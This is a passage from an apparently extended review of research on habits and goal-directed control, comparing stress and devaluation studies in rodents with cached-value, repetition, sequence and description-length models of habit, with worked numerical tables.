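Stressed mice ignored devaluation, but either activating the basolateral pathway or silencing the central one reversed this effect. After eight days of training on an interval schedule, unstressed mice also kept pressing for devalued food, unless the researchers had silenced the central pathway during training. Stress may therefore speed up a process that normally takes long practice.

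Activating the central pathway made mice insensitive to devaluation only if they had also experienced one stressor a day. The daily stressor alone did not have this effect.

The groups were small, and the treatments did not always improve goal-directed control. Unstressed mice did not reliably respond to devaluation after a drug activated the basolateral pathway (p = 0.38, 6 mice) or silenced the central one (p = 0.46, 13 mice). Giovanniello and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have disrupted normal activity in these mice. An earlier study found that destroying the basolateral pathway did not prevent animals from learning what their actions produced. The researchers think other connections may have compensated, which would be harder during a few seconds of silencing.

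#### Stress that leaves the first lesson intact

Two weeks of stress do not always make actions habitual. In *CRF Receptor Type 1 Modulates the Nigrostriatal Dopamine Projection*, Becchi, Burton and colleagues (2026) kept about half of 62 male rats in a restraining tube for two hours a day for 14 days. The rats then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution. The restrained rats favoured the lever for the food they still wanted, just as the unrestrained rats did.

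The researchers then swapped the foods that the two levers produced. Before each new training session, some rats from each group had to swim for five minutes as an acute stressor. Rats that had experienced only restraint or only swimming adapted to the swap, but rats that had experienced both did not. In the final test, these rats pressed the two levers about equally. If they had relied on what they had first learned, they would have favoured the wrong lever.

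The different results may come from the kind of stress or from the task. Giovanniello and colleagues varied the stressors and gave their mice a single lever, while Becchi and colleagues gave their rats two levers for two foods. Having two levers for two foods helps keep rats goal-directed. Chronic stress may also matter mainly when something else makes learning harder. Smeets and colleagues cite a study in which acute stress shifted people towards habits only in combination with chronic stress. Yet in the Málaga experiment, the stress people reported in questionnaires for the past three months did not predict who would keep pressing for gold.

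### Does the habit take over?

Saying that a habit takes over implies that the animal could still act on its goals if the habit did not interfere. Overtrained rats fit this description because they respond to devaluation again when researchers silence the infralimbic cortex.

Stressed mice may never have learned what the lever produces. Silencing the basolateral pathway made unstressed mice ignore devaluation after only four training sessions, on a schedule that usually keeps mice goal-directed. The simplest explanation is that these mice did not learn which food their presses produced. If stress has the same effect, stressed mice press out of habit because they don't know which food pressing produces, and the habit need not be unusually strong.

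But silencing the central pathway also made stressed mice sensitive to devaluation, although it did not directly restore activity in the basolateral pathway. The central pathway may interfere with learning about outcomes, or it may build a habit that stops the mouse from using what it has learned. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because the researchers changed activity only during training. Silencing the dorsolateral striatum of stressed mice just before the test could help separate them. If the mice then pressed less for devalued food, they must have learned during training what the lever produced.

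## Are habits really model-free learning?

Daw, Niv and Dayan equated habits with model-free learning in 2005. This explained exactly why overtrained rats ignore devaluation, because a cached value does not change until the animal acts again and experiences the result. Equating the two also connected habits to dopamine, which rats seem to need in the dorsal striatum to form a lever-pressing habit. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) adds that dopamine changes connections between the cortex and the striatum as the theory predicts. Drugs and genes that affect dopamine also alter how much people learn from results that are better or worse than expected.

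But an animal could ignore an outcome's value without having stored any value. Thorndike is best known for the law of effect, which holds that animals repeat actions that bring reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* points out that he also proposed a law of exercise, which holds that people tend to repeat what they have done before, regardless of reward.

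### Habits from repetition alone

In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig built a theory of habit on this second law. Its rule for updating an action's habit strength, H, is the one that action prediction errors would train:

H ← H + α(a − H)

Here, a is 1 for the action the animal took and 0 for every other action. The table compares this rule with the cached-value rule over four choices between A and B. All values start at 0.5, a win is worth 1, and α is 0.2.

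| Choice and result | Cached value of A | Cached value of B | Habit strength of A | Habit strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, win | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A, no win | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| A, no win | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| B, win | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The cached value is now higher for B, which was rewarded the only time the animal tried it, but the habit strength is higher for A, because the animal chose it three times out of four.

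Ordinary lever training barely distinguishes the two rules. If the cached value and the habit strength both start at 0 and every press brings food worth 1, they rise together. They diverge only when the food stops. Each unrewarded press then lowers the cached value but slightly strengthens the habit, which weakens only when the rat does something else.

Like the value-free controller that Greenstreet and colleagues simulated, this habit system depends on another system to find the good actions. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that it learns from every action, including those the goal-directed system chose. In their simulation, action A brought a reward half the time and action B never did, and after 1,000 trials these odds swapped. The goal-directed system soon valued B more, but the habit system kept favouring A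 until the simulated animal had been choosing B consistently for some time.

This theory groups cached values with planning in a goal-directed system, because both serve to get reward. Miller and colleagues argue that this grouping fits the evidence from the brain better. Lesions separate habits from goal-directed action fairly cleanly, but signals of model-based and model-free learning largely overlap, mostly in regions that animals need for goal-directed action. The macaque recordings fit this view only partly, since Miranda and colleagues found both kinds of value signal in the putamen, a region that researchers link to habit.

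Repetition could also explain why habits are fast. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a preference for each response builds up until one reaches a threshold. Habit strength sets where each preference starts, and the animal's current goals set how fast it grows. If the threshold is 10 and a preference grows by 1 at each step, a response with no habit behind it takes ten steps, while one that starts at 6 takes four. The model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation without an arbitrator. However, it predicts a head start for the habitual response even when that response is wrong, while Wagner and colleagues found a head start only when the habit pointed to the better target.

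### Habits as sequences of actions

Balleine and Dezfouli propose that a habit is a series of movements that practice has joined into one unit. An overtrained rat may approach the lever, press it, go to the food tray and put its head in, all as a single action. A goal-directed system chooses the whole series for its outcome, and the rat then performs the movements in order without evaluating each one. The rat can therefore ignore the value of the outcome of a step within the series.

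Balleine and Dezfouli's best evidence from rats is an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues, who recorded whether the rats went straight to the food tray after each lever press. Rats pressed less overall for a devalued food. But devaluation reduced presses followed by a tray visit less than it reduced presses without one, so presses followed by a visit made up a larger share of the pressing for the devalued food than for the valued one.

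People seem to form such sequences in the two-step task. Suppose someone chooses A, then the left-hand option, and wins. If they choose A again but a rare transition takes them to the other screen, the left-hand option there is a different one, with its own chance of winning. Balleine and Dezfouli found that people still tended to repeat their second response. They did this only when they had also repeated their first choice, so they had not simply come to prefer the left. They responded in under 379 milliseconds when they completed the sequence, but took more than 437 milliseconds when they broke it. A model in which people can choose whole sequences reproduced the choices at both stages, while the usual mixture of planning and caching reproduced only the first-stage choices.

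The weak point of this theory is identifying where a sequence ends. If the food is the outcome of the whole sequence, devaluing it should make the goal-directed system stop choosing that sequence. Balleine and Dezfouli accept this, and argue that rats persist when the devalued food falls inside the sequence. Unless researchers can find the boundaries of a sequence before they devalue the food, the theory can explain the result whether the rats stop or persist.

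### People who do not learn from their mistakes

People usually repeat rewarded actions most, so most experiments cannot separate the effects of learning about value from those of repetition. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) separated them by analysing errors in seven data sets from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia.

In six of the sets, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate. The number of pictures in a block varied from two to six so that comparing blocks would separate working memory from slower learning, as in Westbrook and colleagues' task. Because each picture had two wrong keys, people's errors also showed which wrong key they preferred.

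Suppose the second key is correct for a triangle, and someone has wrongly pressed the first key twice and the third key once. If each key starts at one third and the learning rate is 0.2, the two rules give opposite predictions about the next mistake:

| | First key (two errors) | Third key (one error) | Likelier next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | 0.21 | 0.27 | Third key |
| Habit strength (Collins's version) | 0.57 | 0.47 | First key |

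Collins's version of the habit rule only raises the strength of the chosen key, while Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's version also lowers the strength of the others.

With few pictures, people avoided the errors they had made before. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that had blocks of that size. In two data sets, people repeated earlier errors *more* often late in learning. Random responding could not explain this, because enough of it to hide the avoidance would also have made people much less accurate.

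Collins then fitted models that mix a fast and a slow process:

P(key) = w × P(working memory) + (1 − w) × P(slow process)

The weight w falls once there are more pictures than a person can hold in mind. If someone can hold three and w is 0.9 for three pictures, it is 0.45 for six. Models with cached values as the slow process predicted that people would keep avoiding their past errors even with six pictures. They predicted this even when the cached values ignored errors entirely, because working memory still had some influence. Fitting the data required a slow process that pulled people back towards keys they had already pressed, right or wrong. A model with such a process fitted best in the first six data sets. It also fitted best in the seventh, which came from 34 people doing a version of the task where the correct key brought positive feedback only 92 or 77 per cent of the time.

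Neither process is standard reinforcement learning. Working memory uses rewards but forgets quickly and holds little, while the slow process retains what it learns but cannot find the right answer by itself. In a simulated choice between two options, the slow process alone performed at chance. When a simple memory of the latest rewards guided half of the choice, the slow process came to favour the better option. From these choices alone, a researcher could easily mistake the slow process for a learner with cached values.

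Results may still have some effect on the slow process. In the best model, correct answers and errors both strengthened a link, but errors could do so at a lower rate. Correct answers could therefore build habits faster than errors, which is inconsistent with the pure repetition theory.

### What standard models miss

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, reached a related conclusion with a different method. The 862 people in their study chose repeatedly among four options that each gave between 1 and 100 points, and these rewards drifted over time. The researchers replaced parts of a standard learning model with neural networks, which can learn almost any rule, and measured how well each version predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used to train it. Random guessing would predict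 25 per cent of choices correctly.

| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | One value per option, and which option the person chose last | 60.6% |
| Networks in place of its equations | The same | 60.8% |
| Networks with context | Also the stored numbers for the other options | 65.4% |
| Networks with memory | Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
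| Unrestricted network | Any pattern in past choices and rewards | 68.3% |

A better equation for updating one value per option would therefore hardly help, because people remember more than a running average. Suppose an option has just given 60 points. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, its cached value is 62.5 if it gave 80 the time before, and 52.5 if it gave 40. People were more likely to choose the option again in the second case, as if they expected the rise to continue, although cached values predict the opposite.

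In the memory model, the latest reward sets an option's new value regardless of the old one, and the memory of earlier rewards adjusts how strongly it does so. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports something similar for a similar task. In the program its automated search produced, each new reward overwrites the chosen option's value, and only the other options' values change gradually.

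Like Collins's results, Eckstein and colleagues' results separate the effects of past rewards from those of past choices, and show no sign that people gradually average the rewards from each option. They offer less support for the idea that habits are simple repetition. People often chose one option many times in a row, but they also tended to try all four in turn, which a rule that strengthens the last action would not produce. The payments also kept changing, which discourages habits. Because the researchers fitted one model to everybody, some of the memory model's advantage may come from capturing differences between people, although further analyses suggested that this was not the main source of the advantage.

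### More than two kinds of control

Collins and Cockburn object more broadly that "model-based" and "model-free" learning each involve several separate abilities. A planner has to learn where actions lead, judge what the results are worth, search ahead, and turn the values into a choice. A model-free learner needs some of the same abilities, and it also has to work out which situation it is in. If it does this cleverly, it can look like a planner, as misreadings of the two-step task show. A drug that makes someone "less model-based" could have affected any of these abilities.

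They also separate several contrasts that people often merge: habitual versus goal-directed, emotional versus calm, and intuitive versus explicit. The equations for caching and planning contain no terms for emotion or awareness. The evidence linking model-free learning to habit is also weak. People who plan more in the two-step task tend to be more goal-directed in other tests, but researchers have struggled to find a matching link between model-free choice and habits.

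Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, keep two systems but do not decide in advance what each one computes. The principle in their title comes from research on data compression and favours the simplest description that still captures the data well. They apply it to behaviour by training a flexible policy and a simple default policy together, to make this quantity as large as possible:

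reward − λ × (complexity of the default + difference between the two policies)

The number λ sets how much simplicity matters. The flexible policy chooses the actions but is penalized for departing from the default. The default has to match the flexible policy as closely as possible while staying simple, so it learns the actions that the flexible policy takes most often.

This explains why long training makes behaviour harder to change. Suppose pressing a lever no longer affects how much food arrives, and the flexible policy would now press on only 10 per cent of occasions. If the default policy presses on half of them, the difference between the policies is 0.53 bits. If long training has raised the default to 90 per cent, the difference is 2.54 bits, so the penalty for changing behaviour is almost five times as large. In the simulations, longer training slowed the response to such a change,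 and removing the default reduced this slowing, as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in animals.

In the two-step task, the flexible policy behaved like a planner and the default like a model-free learner, but only with carefully chosen settings. With other settings, either policy could plan, follow rewards or repeat its earlier choices. The theory gives a reason for having a simple system beside a more complex one, but because it allows so many outcomes, it does little to settle whether habits store values.

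### What cached values still explain

Even if habits are not cached values, the brain may still use cached values for other things. Repetition cannot explain why mice come to favour a port where researchers stimulate dopamine in their ventral striatum, or why rats press a lever to receive such stimulation. Something has to make a rewarded action more likely before the animal has repeated it much, and in many tasks a reward prediction error in the striatum is still the best candidate.

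Collins does not rule this out. A model with working memory, habit and cached values fitted worse than the model without cached values, but both could reproduce the pattern of errors. When people are tested without feedback long after learning, working memory cannot help them, and their choices depend on what they learned gradually, in line with standard reinforcement learning. Collins and Cockburn suggest that learning through dopamine is probably slow, and that fast human learning relies on memory. If so, a task that shows each picture 10 to 15 times is poorly suited to detecting learning through dopamine.

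Eckstein and colleagues' second model also gives the standard equation some support. They let a network learn any rule for updating a single value per option, and it learned one close to the standard rule. The equation may summarize gradual reward learning well, even though people usually rely on more than gradual reward learning.

### An experiment that separates repetition from value

To decide between the theories, researchers need to vary how often an animal takes an action without varying how much reward the action brings on average. Suppose a mouse has two ports that each give a reward on half of its visits, but only one port lights up on each trial, and on 80% of trials it is the left one. The cached values of both ports settle around 0.5, but the habit strengths settle around 0.8 for the left port and 0.2 for the right. If both ports then light up and neither gives a reward, only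 the repetition theory predicts that the mouse will prefer the left.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) gave people one task that independently varied the value of the options and how often people chose them over several days of training, and another task with no rewards. They preregistered the study and tested people under time pressure. Choosing an option more often in training led to a stronger habit in the test, and the results suggest that habits can form without external reward. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* also found that repetition explains some biases that researchers had attributed to how the brain scales values.

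This is good evidence that repetition matters, but Nebe and colleagues note that choosing something can also make people like it more, so repetition might still work partly through value. Someone might also prefer a familiar option because they are surer of how much reward it gives. A stronger test would make the frequent option the *less* valuable one, devalue it after training, and silence the dorsolateral striatum in half of the animals. If the preference for the frequent option survived devaluation but disappeared with silencing, it would be a habit in the original sense, and past reward could not explain it.

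Nebe and colleagues also compared their two tasks with four established ones, including devaluation tests and a version of the two-step task. They found no evidence that the different measures of habit were related to each other or to the habits people reported in daily life. Researchers who use different tests may therefore be studying different things and calling them all habits, much as Collins and Cockburn feared.

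Animals with damage to the network for goal-directed control may keep pressing for food they refuse to eat. Pressing driven by a cached value should soon stop. A value that starts at 0.99 falls below 0 after four presses if the food is now worth −1 and the learning rate is 0.2. A habit built on repetition would only get stronger. Continued pressing therefore favours repetition, unless these animals learn much more slowly or the damage also stops them from registering how bad the food is.

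### What kind of substitute is a habit?

If habits are cached values, they can replace planning and still change with reward. An animal that lost the ability to plan would adapt slowly, but it would still learn from rewards to choose better actions.

A habit built on repetition can only preserve choices that something else made. Suppose a rat has only its habit system left, with a habit strength of 0.8 for pressing, and so presses 80 per cent of the time. On average, its presses raise the habit strength as much as its other actions lower it, so the strength stays near 0.8 whether or not food arrives. Such a habit works as a back-up while the world stays the same. Moskovitz and colleagues' default policy has a similar limit. After they removed the flexible network from a simulated agent that had learned to go to either of two goals, the agent went only to the goal it had visited more often,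 whichever one they asked for.

In Balleine and Dezfouli's theory, a habit replaces only the planning between the steps of a sequence. The goal-directed system still has to choose the sequence, so the habit reduces that system's work but cannot take over if the system fails.

The Cardiff rats with prelimbic damage pose a problem for the last two theories, because they learned to press at the normal rate without goal-directed control. If habits come from repetition alone, something else must have taught these rats to press. Miller and colleagues could answer that the rats still had cached values, which in their theory belong to the goal-directed system. Balleine and Dezfouli could answer that the damage left the goal-directed system faulty but still working. On either answer, whatever replaced planning in these rats was not a habit, at least at first.
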